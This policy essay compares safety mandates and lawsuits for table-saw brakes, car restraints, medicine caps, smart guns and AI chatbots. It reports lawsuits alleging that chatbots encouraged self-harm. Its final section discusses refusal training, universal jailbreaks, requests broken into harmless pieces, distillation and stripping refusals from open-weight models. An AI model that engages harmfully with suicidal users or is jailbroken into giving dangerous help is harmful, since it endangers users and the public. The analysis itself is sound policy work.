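Saw makers had an incentive not to add brakes, whether or not they conspired. Suppose a company's ordinary saws cause 500 serious injuries a year, and one victim in 200 sues and wins $1 million. The company pays $2.5 million a year. If it starts fitting brakes to its new saws, and this helps one in 50 victims of the old saws to win, it pays $10 million a year until the old saws wear out. Its competitors' costs also rise, although they have changed nothing, so each company is better off if nobody adds brakes first.

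Federal evidence rules reduce the problem but don't remove it. An injured person generally can't use a company's later safety improvement to prove that its earlier product was defective. This protection doesn't apply if the company disputes that the improvement was feasible, as saw manufacturers did. It also doesn't cover improvements made by other companies. Byron therefore let Anderson's jury hear about design changes that the defendants and their rivals made after 2004.

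Byron also thought the jury could reasonably infer that the industry had colluded to keep flesh detection off its saws. The evidence was mixed. Witnesses said that Ryobi had stopped negotiating with Gass so that it could develop its own device, and that the manufacturers' joint venture aimed to avoid his royalties with a "really inexpensive" alternative. A group that wants to keep a device off the market has little reason to develop a cheap version of it. The evidence fits a dispute over royalties at least as well as a fear of lawsuits, and Ryobi had always called Gass's terms unreasonable.

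In Anderson's case, the manufacturers' experts said that flesh detection would double the saw's weight and raise its price tenfold. But the companies had estimated in internal documents from 2001 that it would add less than $100 to the cost of making the saw and bring the retail price to $230. A regulator relying on manufacturers' comments might never have seen those figures. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over such documents, which is one of the better reasons to keep allowing lawsuits even where a mandate exists.

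### Did the verdicts change what was sold?

The lawsuits seem to have changed very little. Woodworking Network's *SawStop type technology at center of table saw controversy* reported about 60 pending suits in March 2010, shortly after Osorio's verdict, and Johnson & Bell counted more than 200 by the end of 2014. The Verdict noted that year that no other manufacturer had licensed SawStop's system or offered a competing one. When JLC's *A Win for Flesh-Sensing Technology* covered the ruling in Anderson's case in late 2015, SawStop still sold the only saws with flesh-sensing technology, though Bosch was about to launch one.

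Bosch may have been responding partly to the lawsuits, but the joint venture it belonged to was working on flesh detection before Osorio's trial. The import ban took Bosch's saw off the market in 2017, which no injured person's lawsuit could have prevented.

A rough calculation suggests that the other manufacturers held out because the lawsuits cost them less than adding a brake would have. If all 200 plaintiffs had won as much as Osorio, the awards would have totaled $300 million. Americans buy roughly 650,000 table saws each year, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, so over the nine years from 2006, when Osorio sued, to 2014, the awards would have come to about $51 a saw. SawStop put the parts alone for its brake at $58, and the Commission's lowest estimate of the full manufacturing cost was $193. Legal fees would raise the $51, but several plaintiffs lost and Anderson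 won very little, so the suits probably cost well under $51 a saw.

The cost was so low mainly because few injured people sued. Emergency departments treated about 4,700 table-saw amputations in 2015. At that rate, there would have been one suit for about every 200 amputations, not counting less serious injuries. Shavell's remedy for injurers who usually escape liability is to scale up the damages, but here that would mean multiplying them by about 200, which no court would do. More victims might have sued if the early cases had been easier to win, but a trial with engineers on both sides is expensive, and most people who cut themselves on a saw presumably blame themselves.

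### Does meeting a safety standard protect a manufacturer?

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company that follows a federal safety rule can still be sued. The U.S. Code's *Private remedies* (2022) provides that compliance "shall not relieve any person from liability" under state law. A federal appeals court, in an opinion on FindLaw, noted that another section also preserves state-law remedies. If the table-saw rule had taken effect, a company whose saw passed the 3.5 millimetre test could still have been sued for lacking, say, a riving knife on the saw.

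The same section bars manufacturers from using the Commission's inaction as evidence. A saw company therefore probably can't tell a jury that the government considered for 22 years whether to require flesh detection and decided not to. This seems fair, since the Commission gave no safety reason for dropping the rule.

Voluntary standards have no fixed legal effect. The jury that rejected Stollings's claim heard that his saw met UL's standard. Judge Byron kept the same kind of evidence from Anderson's jury because the standard dealt with blade guards, while Anderson's complaint was about the lack of flesh detection. Jurors might have thought that meeting the guard standard excused that lack. They still heard that Anderson was working without the guard and could hold that against him.

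Byron's approach is a good way to treat a partial safeguard. Meeting a standard is evidence about the failure mode it addresses but shows little about others. The ruling in Alicea applied similar reasoning to a laser-cutting system whose operator, Luis Prieto, died when a steel beam crushed him in a narrow gap between two parts of the machine. The manufacturer had originally fenced off one way into the gap, and the trial judge thought that was enough. The appeals court sent the design claims back for trial because people could reach the gap by other routes. A jury could find that the machine also needed an emergency stop and a pressure-sensitive mat that would halt it when someone stood in the gap.

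The manufacturer argued that those devices would have made the machine more dangerous by encouraging people to enter the gap. The court left that to the jury as well. About two weeks earlier, another appeals court had revived a claim that a lawn mower needed an independent brake, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Hillman v. The Toro Co* (2026). American courts are still willing to let juries consider whether a product with one safeguard should have had another.

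The alternative is a safe harbour, which would protect any company that met the standard. This would have given saw manufacturers a strong reason to adopt the brake and removed much of the fear of going first. But a company with a safe harbour has less reason to deal with anything the standard leaves out. A reasonable compromise would protect a company only against claims about the failure mode the standard covers, and only while the standard is up to date.

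### Chatbots and self-harm

Families have begun to bring similar claims against AI companies. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to its chatbots. She alleged, among other design flaws, that the service did not confirm users' ages, did not let them exclude indecent content and did not give them an adequate way to report problems.

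The company first argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech, a defence no saw manufacturer could use. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, saying she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in it.

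That line is clear enough for an age check but much harder to draw for refusal training, a design decision that shows up only in a model's words. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager, the family can blame defective training, and the company can call the same reply expression. Conway did not have to settle this, and her ruling does not bind other courts. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

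The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide with him at length and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing had ended the conversations. They asked the court to order age checks, parental controls, refusals that users could not talk their way around, and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods.

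OpenAI replied that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. This resembles Ryobi's argument about the missing guard. On the day the family sued, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so people who rely heavily on a chatbot may be the least protected.

Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California on one day in November 2025, four of them over suicides. In December the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. She was not the user, so the companies could not argue that she had misused the product or accepted its terms.

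The Massachusetts factors mostly favour the families in these cases. The harm is extremely severe. It is rare for any one user, but OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Feasibility should be easier to show than it was for saws, particularly if the company's software had already identified the dangerous messages. The main disadvantage is false alarms. A system that ends every conversation about suicide would cut off people looking for help, as well as novelists and nurses who discuss it for their work.

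Causation is much harder to prove when a chatbot user dies by suicide than it was for saw injuries. A brake that stops the blade within a few milliseconds prevents the loss of a finger. It is far less certain that a person would have lived if a chatbot had ended the conversation, because suicide usually has several causes. Companies will probably contest causation more than any other point.

The products did change quickly. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. Character Technologies announced in October that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Legislators and regulators were also pressing both companies, and some states were passing laws on companion chatbots, so the lawsuits weren't the only cause. Software companies also had less to fear than saw manufacturers from going first. They needed no patent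 licence, and an update reaches existing users at once, whereas a saw manufacturer that adopts a brake still faces years of injuries from saws it has already sold.

### The European directive

Conway had to decide whether one app was a product, but the European Union has settled that question for software by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm without having to prove that the company was careless.

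The directive also makes it easier to prove what went wrong inside a complicated system. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link between the defect and the injury, or both, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. These rules should help someone who has been injured by a model but has no access to its training records.

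Under the directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the injury that occurred. Meeting every requirement does not generally protect the company, though the court takes the requirements into account. Compliance is a defence only if the law required the defect. So a mandate for a single AI safeguard would make it easier to sue companies that ignored it, without generally protecting those that complied.

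The directive also provides that a product is not defective merely because a better one is or later becomes available. This weakens the fear that Osorio described, since one company's improvement does not by itself make its competitors' products defective. However, a company can be liable for failing to supply a safety update within its control. A developer that knows how to prevent a dangerous response but leaves an old model unchanged would run a considerable risk of liability.

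### Harms that courts handle badly

Saw and chatbot cases suit the courts partly because someone can identify the victim and the product. Many similar injuries also give courts and companies a chance to learn. The saw cases produced evidence about guards, weight, false alarms and cost over more than a decade, and a better verdict in a later case could offset a mistaken one.

Lawsuits don't work well for a rare disaster, such as an epidemic started by someone who had help from an AI model. There may be no earlier case to learn from, and the developer might be unable to pay for even a small part of the harm.

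Proof is the other obstacle, as one part of the Alicea ruling shows. Prieto's estate also sued because the barrier was missing on the day he died. That claim failed because the estate couldn't show that he had more likely than not entered where the barrier should have been. There were at least three ways into the gap, and nobody had seen which one he used.

Someone planning an attack might likewise use several AI models, some textbooks and a search engine. Suppose three developers had equally weak safeguards and one of their models supplied the crucial step, but nobody can establish which. Each developer has a one-in-three chance of being responsible, so under the ordinary rule none of them pays. Lawsuits therefore give a developer that expects this outcome little reason to spend more on safeguards.

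## What happened when other single safeguards were required?

Some mandates for a single safeguard, such as airbags and child-resistant medicine caps, have saved many lives, but others have backfired. A device that kept a car from starting until its driver buckled up lasted little more than a year before Congress banned it. New Jersey's law on "smart" handguns seems to have helped keep them off the market nationwide. California's clean-gasoline rules exposed refiners to royalty claims from a company that had taken part in the rulemaking.

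### The car that would not start

A 1967 federal standard required seat belts in new cars, but in the early 1970s most Americans still didn't wear them. In 1972 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, also required a warning buzzer and light. Drivers turned them off by knotting the belt or by fastening it and tucking it behind the seat.

From August 1973, new cars had to have either automatic crash protection or an ignition interlock, which prevented the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Most carmakers chose the interlock, and at first it worked very well. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), observers in 19 cities found that about 67% of drivers in cars with the interlock wore belts, compared with 28% in the previous year's models.

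The gain shrank as owners disconnected the interlock. In *FMVSS Interpretation*, a letter to a member of Congress, Schneider (1974) answered a question from a man who had received a commercial offer for a device to defeat it.

NHTSA could have anticipated this. In the one study it had funded beforehand, which used rental cars, a third of the drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock, not significantly more than the 49% and 51% with two systems that only gave a reminder.

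Congress barred regulators in October 1974 from requiring interlocks or any buzzer lasting more than eight seconds. The short reminder that replaced interlocks made little difference in a later test with rental cars, where 13.1% of drivers who got the reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers who got none. Regulators still can't require an interlock under the U.S. Code's *Title 49, §30124*. The earlier wording, preserved in a note to the U.S. Code, also stopped them from accepting one as a way to comply, but Congress removed that part in 2012.

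The interlock increased belt use far more than anything NHTSA had tried before. But it annoyed careful drivers as well as careless ones, including anyone who wanted to move a car a few yards. Because of the backlash, NHTSA also lost milder options, such as a longer buzzer.

### From automatic belts to airbags

NHTSA went back to protection that requires no effort from the occupant. Its 1977 rule let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts, which are attached to the door and close around the occupant. The agency expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981, manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and most of these belts would be a type that owners could detach and leave off permanently. NHTSA decided the rule might achieve very little for its cost of about $1 billion, and rescinded it.

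The Supreme Court ruled in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. White (1983) wrote for the Court that if detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA should at least have considered requiring airbags. All nine justices agreed on that. Five also thought NHTSA had dismissed detachable belts too quickly. People have to buckle an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt keeps working until somebody disconnects it, so it protects people who wouldn't bother to do either.

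White also called revoking a rule "substantially different" from failing to act, and required more explanation for a revocation. That helps explain how the Consumer Product Safety Commission could drop its table-saw proposal, which had never become a rule, with so little explanation.

The Department of Transportation issued a new rule in 1984. It applied to 10% of each manufacturer's 1987 cars, and the share rose in steps to 100% for 1990 cars. The department offered to drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the country's population passed seat-belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers lobbied hard for such laws. The states missed the target, but by 1992 belt laws applied to 93% of Americans.

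These laws may have done more good than the devices. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010) reports that lap-and-shoulder belts reduce the risk of death by 45% for people in the front seats, and that airbags reduce it by 11% for drivers.

Automatic belts turned out to be a poor design. Many had an automatic shoulder strap but a lap belt that the occupant had to fasten, and anyone who forgot could slide under the strap in a crash. Manufacturers moved to airbags, and in 1991 Congress required them in all cars built after September 1997 and in light trucks a year later.

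Airbags reduce a driver's risk of death by 31% in purely frontal crashes, 19% in all frontal crashes and 11% in crashes of every kind. The figure falls because the broader groups include more crashes in which a frontal airbag gives little protection. Even so, NHTSA estimates that airbags saved 27,022 people between 1987 and mid-2008.

Airbags also killed more than 290 people in crashes of minor or moderate severity. They saved about 93 lives for each person they killed, but the ratio was much worse for passengers in the early years. By November 1996, NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 164 passengers and had confirmed that they had killed 32, of whom 31 were children. Most of the children who died over the whole period were unbelted or in rear-facing seats that put their heads close to the bag.

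NHTSA responded by revising the rule several times. In 1997 it changed the certification test so that manufacturers could fit less forceful bags, and let dealers install an off switch for owners with a good reason to want one. A rule issued in 2000 required bags that pose less risk to children and small adults, and all new light vehicles had to comply by September 2007. Safety groups and carmakers also ran a campaign to get children into the back seat. In 1996, 78% of parents thought the front seat was safe for a young child in a car with a passenger airbag, but by 2002 only 18% did. By the end of 2008, NHTSA had not confirmed any child deaths caused by airbags in cars from model year 2004 or later.

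The campaign probably deserves much of the credit. Between 1995 and 2001, airbag deaths fell by about two-thirds among children up to age three, most of whom had moved to the back seat, but only a little among those aged eight to twelve, most of whom had not.

Requiring a device in every car also allows a defect in it to spread very widely. Airbag inflators made by one supplier, Takata, deteriorated in heat and humidity, and some exploded. NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States, and the recall covers about 67 million airbags in vehicles from 19 manufacturers. More recently, repairers have replaced deployed airbags with inflators that were probably imported illegally. NHTSA's *What to Know* reports ten deaths from these inflators between May 2023 and February 2026, in crashes that people should have survived. A saw brake also needs a new cartridge after it fires, so a mandate for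 brakes could create a similar market for dangerous copies.

### Do protected people take more risks?

Risk compensation means that people who feel better protected may take more risks, which offsets some of the added safety. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for it in the 1970s, in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*. He argued that drivers accept some danger in order to arrive sooner or pay less attention, and that they drive faster when a seat belt makes a crash less harmful to them.

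A little algebra shows how much extra risk it would take to cancel a safeguard's benefit. Suppose a device removes a fraction *e* of the harm from each accident, and accidents increase by a fraction *a*. The harm that remains, as a share of the original, is:

(1 − *e*) × (1 + *a*)

The benefit disappears when accidents rise by a proportion of *e* ÷ (1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of harm the safeguard prevents. A 12% increase in crashes would cancel the benefit of an airbag that prevents 11% of deaths. The increase would have to be 82% for a belt that prevents 45%, and a saw brake that removes 90% of the harm would lose its benefit only if there were ten times as many accidents. Risk compensation is therefore a much more serious objection to a weak safeguard than to a strong one.

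Unlike drivers, pedestrians get no protection from the driver's seat belt, so they suffer the full harm of any extra risk that drivers take. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarises Peltzman as concluding that additional deaths outside cars offset the lives that regulation saved inside them.

Peltzman relied on trends in published death figures, which are a weak test because driving changed in many other ways in the same years. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) used similar evidence and found some compensation, but the direct benefits of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it.

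A rough calculation from more recent figures also suggests that a complete offset is very unlikely. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that all its standards prevented about 40,000 deaths in 2019. Roughly 7,000 pedestrians and cyclists died on American roads that year. Even if drivers who felt safer caused all of those deaths, they would offset less than a fifth of the lives saved. This doesn't rule out extra crashes that harm the protected drivers themselves.

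Peltzman has since called the study "a primitive piece of work" in an interview with Chicago Booth Review, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, but he stands by the theory. He says the remaining debate is about how large the effect is in particular cases. That seems right. The effect is probably real, and for cars it is probably small compared with the benefits.

### Medicine caps and careless parents

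The evidence that protection makes people careless is more troubling in the case of child-resistant medicine caps. Under a 1970 law, American regulators required packaging that young children would find hard to open, first for aspirin in 1972 and then for most oral prescription drugs in 1974.

Child-resistant caps address only one hazard, a small child opening a container, and don't protect against pills left on a counter. The requirement is a performance standard, so pharmacies could use a variety of designs and no single supplier controlled the market. In 1995 the Consumer Product Safety Commission revised the test for adults to require that people aged 50 to 70 be able to open the packages. The change made sense because older people are likely to leave a cap off if they have trouble opening it.

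Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated that requiring child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs saved about 460 children under five between 1974 and 1992, according to Packaging World's *CR packaging matters*. Deaths were 45% lower than the Commission would have expected without the requirement.

The economist Kip Viscusi was much more pessimistic about safety caps in *The Lulling Effect* (1984). Poisonings of young children by aspirin and similar painkillers had risen from 1.1 per 1,000 in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980, as quoted in Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*. Viscusi thought some parents left the caps off because they were a nuisance, while others trusted them too much and let children get at the bottles. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, he reported no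 downward shift in poisonings for products with safety caps and an increase for related products without them, which he attributed to parents becoming less careful with medicines in general.

Peltzman's drivers get something they want, such as a quicker journey, in return for the extra risk, but a parent who wrongly believes a cap is childproof gets very little in return for the lost safety.

Viscusi and Rodgers can both be largely right because Viscusi counted poisonings and Rodgers counted deaths. Most children who swallow medicine survive, and a child slowed down by a cap may swallow fewer pills before an adult steps in. Parents may also have become more likely to report a poisoning. But better medical treatment would have reduced deaths even without caps, so Rodgers's estimate depends on how well he allowed for that. Deaths are the better measure of serious harm, and by that measure the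 caps look like a success. Wichita Liberty says Viscusi found 3,500 additional deaths a year, but it appears to have confused deaths with poisonings. The CPSC's *Poison Prevention Packaging* (2005) puts all such deaths of young children at about 30 a year.

Some parents and pharmacists almost certainly defeated the safeguard. The CPSC's *Child Resistant Containers Save Childrens Lives* describes a 1986 survey of 2,015 poisonings, in which the Commission found that some pharmacists didn't know prescription drugs had to come in child-resistant packaging unless someone asked for an ordinary container. People had often kept the medicine on a kitchen counter or table. Even a properly closed cap may not keep children out. Pharmacy Times (2007) described a news investigation in which children aged three to eight easily opened containers from local pharmacies, though all the containers appeared to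 meet the federal standard.

### The smart-gun law that discouraged smart guns

A smart gun, or personalised handgun, is designed to fire only for its owner or another authorised person. It could stop a child from firing a parent's gun or a thief from using a stolen one, but it would not stop an owner from shooting somebody.

New Jersey passed a law in 2002 that would have made smart guns compulsory once one was sold anywhere in the United States. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130* (2002), the state police would publish a list of approved models about two years after the attorney general reported that such guns were available. According to MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014), dealers in the state would have had to stop selling ordinary handguns within 30 months.

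This gave opponents of the mandate a reason to stop the first sale. A shop in another state that stocked one smart gun could have ended the sale of ordinary handguns in New Jersey. By 2014 the German firm Armatix was selling a pistol in Europe that worked only near a special watch, but no American shop carried it. That May, Loretta Weinberg, New Jersey's senate majority leader, said she and her colleagues would change the law, according to NRA-ILA's *N.J. 'smart gun' law may be reversed* (2014).

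According to the NRA (2023), which opposes the mandate, New Jersey's attorney general decided in 2014 that the Armatix pistol did not meet the state's definition because anyone could fire it while the watch was within range. The ruling kept the mandate from taking effect, but the next smart gun might still have triggered it.

When New Jersey replaced the law in July 2019, smart guns were still not on American shelves. New Jersey 101.5's *Four new NJ gun laws including revamped push for smart guns* reported that the old law had led to threats to boycott any manufacturer that tried to sell one. Fox 29's *Murphy signs bill aimed at making smart guns available* noted that supporters of smart guns also blamed the law for the delay. Both sides rarely blame the same law, so this is fairly good evidence that it did harm. But nobody can say how many smart guns Americans would have bought without it,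 because buyers may have had other doubts, such as whether the gun would fire in an emergency.

The new law, the New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S101* (2019), created a commission to set performance standards and keep a roster of approved models. Once a model is on the roster, dealers must offer at least one smart gun, but they can still sell ordinary guns. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized 'smart' handguns* announced that the commission had adopted its standards. The new law makes the first sale of a smart gun much less threatening to people who want ordinary guns. It also gives up most of the safety benefit that the original law was meant to bring, since buyers can still choose ordinary guns.

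The Small Business Administration's chief counsel for advocacy suggested much the same compromise for table saws.

### Clean gasoline and an undisclosed patent

In the early 1990s the California Air Resources Board wrote rules requiring cleaner-burning gasoline to reduce air pollution from cars. The rules covered the fuel but not how far people drove. Drivers could hardly avoid the new gasoline, since every filling station in the state had to sell it. California revised the rules in 1999, mainly to phase out MTBE, an additive that had contaminated groundwater.

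The oil company Unocal held patents on gasoline that met the standard, although several refiners could make it and the market looked competitive. Refiners had to meet the standard to sell gasoline in California, so they couldn't avoid the patents by making the old fuel. The FTC alleged in its complaint that Unocal had illegally monopolised the technology for making the new fuel. Consumers also sued, alleging that Unocal had misled the board into adopting standards that overlapped with its undisclosed patents, according to their lawyers at Tycko & Zavareei.

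The FTC estimated that the royalties could cost consumers more than $500 million a year. An administrative judge dismissed the complaint, but in July 2004 the commissioners unanimously revived it. The FTC and Unocal settled in the summer of 2005, after the hearing but before a decision. Unocal agreed to stop enforcing the patents, drop its lawsuits over them and release the patents to the public.

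The FTC had more leverage than usual because Chevron was trying to buy Unocal and needed to resolve the FTC's objections to the merger. Unocal settled without admitting that it broke the law (FTC, 2005), so the case never established that it had deceived anyone. Unocal also paid $48 million to settle the consumer suits.

The FTC later claimed that the settlement saved Californians about $500 million a year. The agency was estimating its own success, and it assumed that Unocal would have collected the royalties in full and that refiners would have passed most of them on to consumers. Still, even a fraction of that sum would have been a large payment for a standard that refiners had to meet.

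Unocal was vulnerable to the FTC's case because it had hidden its patents. SawStop's patents were public from the start, so the FTC would have had a much harder time bringing a similar case if a saw mandate had let the company charge high royalties.

### What separated the successes from the failures

The five cases chosen here differ in too many ways to prove a pattern, though they can suggest one. Well-known cases are also likely to overrepresent dramatic failures, because a mandate that quietly worked may never have attracted much attention.

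The safeguards that did best kept working even when users made no effort. Drivers don't have to do anything for airbags or clean gasoline to work. Parents can leave a cap off, but every new bottle comes with another one. The interlock was much easier to defeat because an owner only had to disconnect it once. A saw brake is harder to defeat permanently, since the bypass mode on existing saws ends when the operator turns the saw off.

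It also helps if several companies can supply the safeguard without a rival's permission. Carmakers and pharmacies had a choice of designs, but California's refiners had a choice only until Unocal asserted its patents. Counting the companies that know how to make a safeguard is therefore not enough, because patents may block some of them. The table-saw rule was weakest on this point.

How a rule sets its starting date also matters. Carmakers knew years in advance what share of their cars had to have automatic protection. New Jersey's deadline depended on a sale that opponents of the law could discourage, so it never came. A rule that takes effect only after a new technology reaches the market needs a final date, or a trigger that its opponents can't control.

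Finally, the regulator must look for harm that the safeguard causes or fails to prevent, and be willing to change the rule. NHTSA introduced the interlock without adequate field trials, and Congress scrapped it before the agency could improve it. With airbags, NHTSA investigated individual deaths, found out who was at risk and changed the requirements. But after confirming the first child killed by an airbag in 1993, it took until 1997 to change the test to allow weaker bags.

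## What does refusal training prevent, and what does it leave open?

Refusal training stops most people who openly ask an AI model for dangerous help. It slows down people determined to get around it, but it does very little once somebody has downloaded a model and altered it. It also does little to prevent harm that starts without a harmful request, such as when a model makes a mistake or an agent breaks into a server to finish a job.

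### How a model learns to refuse

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a request for bomb-making instructions much as it would a request for a recipe. Developers change this with further training, which begins by showing the model many requests, each paired with the answer they want. For a dangerous request, that answer is a polite refusal.

Examples can't cover everything people might ask, so developers add preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a separate model to predict which of several answers raters would prefer. The raters may be people or another AI model. Developers then adjust the main model towards answers that the separate model scores highly. If raters prefer answers that refuse dangerous requests, the main model learns to refuse similar requests it has never seen. It may also learn to refuse harmless requests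 that look similar.

Both methods leave the model to infer the rule from cases. OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models on the rule itself, using a method called deliberative alignment. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The developers attach a written safety policy to a request and tell a reasoning model to consult the policy before it answers. They record the reasoning and the answer, and a second model that can see the policy filters out unsafe answers. The developers then train the model on the remaining examples, with the policy removed from the requests, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

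These models could still only comply or refuse, and which they did depended heavily on how malicious a request sounded. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, o3 received two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. It answered one in full and refused the other. Since the information was the same, at least one response was wrong.

For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to what it calls safe-completions, which focus more on the danger of the answer than on the user's apparent motive. The model can answer in full, give general guidance without operational details, or decline and suggest something safer. A question about how car thieves work gets a broad overview of well-known methods. Someone who announces a plan to blow up a building gets a refusal, even if the information they want is fairly general. This is still refusal training in a broad sense, because the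 model learns to withhold dangerous content.

During training, each answer gets a score between 0 and 1 for helpfulness and another for safety:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a request could help someone build a weapon, and the model's reward is its answer's helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. A detailed answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A general answer that scores 0.6 and 1 gets 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer. But the model can also get a higher reward by giving a more helpful answer that is slightly less safe. An answer that breaks the policy slightly, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, would get 0.63, which is more than the fully safe general answer gets. Whether this happens in practice depends on how harshly the developer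 grades borderline answers.

OpenAI tested the change on two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. It gave them about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and graded four answers to each. The version with safe-completion training gave safer answers to dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and did about as well on the rest. It was also more helpful, and its mistakes were less severe.

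The comparison is good evidence that the new training caused the improvement. However, "safe" meant only that an answer complied with OpenAI's own policy. The prompts also came from everyday use of ChatGPT, so the results are a poor guide to what happens when an expert spends a day attacking the model.

Some researchers favor a firmer line between answering and refusing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a way to keep that line while making refusals more constructive.

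### People who ask openly

Refusal training works best against openly malicious requests. Yuan and colleagues call it a strong mitigation for them, and their newer method did no better than refusal training on these requests. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced systems, noted in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that some models still answered some malicious requests directly, without anyone having to trick them.

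Stopping open requests is still valuable, because AI can help beginners do things that used to require training. UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would. Writing good instructions is easier than carrying them out, but a refusal at this point would remove a lot of help.

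Refusal training burdens people who have good reasons to ask. Yuan and colleagues point out that when a model could only comply or refuse, its developer had to choose between rules like "never answer virology requests" and the risk of giving out dangerous details. Partial answers reduce this burden but don't remove it. For example, GPT-5 won't give the operator of a licensed fireworks display the figures for a firing circuit, and instead recommends the manufacturer's data sheet. This is a nuisance for a professional, but probably one worth accepting.

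### People who try to get round it

UK AISI has found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system it has tested. The forbidden information these attacks extracted was about as accurate as it would have been if the model had no safeguards.

The effort needed to bypass safeguards varied widely. In tests of biological misuse, one system took an expert ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new attack. Refusal training can't explain all of the improvement, because companies had also added real-time monitoring and were working harder to find and fix jailbreaks.

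Other subjects had much weaker protection. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies said that getting past safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The gap may have narrowed for cybersecurity. The Decoder reported that in 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how effective the final version was.

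More capable models don't automatically resist attacks better. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. UK AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. This is fairly good news for regulators, because they can require effort more easily than a scientific breakthrough.

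Seven hours of expert work would deter an impulsive user but not a group prepared to spend months on a weapon. A beginner would probably need far longer. If someone publishes a working attack, everybody else can use it in minutes until the developer fixes the weakness, so only one person has to spend the hours finding it.

### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

Some harmful projects can be broken into requests that are each harmless on their own. A model's response depends on the current conversation, and each question may be one that a student would ask. Safe-completions help a little because they limit the detail in an answer even when the purpose looks innocent. But acceptable answers can still add up to something dangerous, and a user can spread the questions across multiple accounts or different companies' models.

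Companies already face an industrial-scale version of this problem in distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns that often use networks of fraudulent accounts. A single request for working code looks like ordinary use, so refusing it would also deny help to legitimate users. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new defences had cut the data harvested by around 90% to 99%, but a company can measure this only for the campaigns it knows about. Someone who needs twenty answers rather than millions would also leave much less of a pattern to detect.

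### Models that anyone can alter

Refusal training is weakest in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. UK AISI found that basic techniques can remove the refusals cheaply. Users can also switch off any monitoring software that comes with the model, and the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies it no longer controls. According to Davies, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The training still works for people who use the model as supplied, but regulators are mostly worried about other users.

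This also limits what refusals in closed models can achieve. If a leading closed model refuses to help with something dangerous, an open-weight model with the same ability may be available a few months later. In its 2025 report, UK AISI cited outside data that put the gap at four to eight months, and noted that the gap had narrowed over the previous two years. Distilling closed models can shorten it further, and Anthropic complains that companies have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities.

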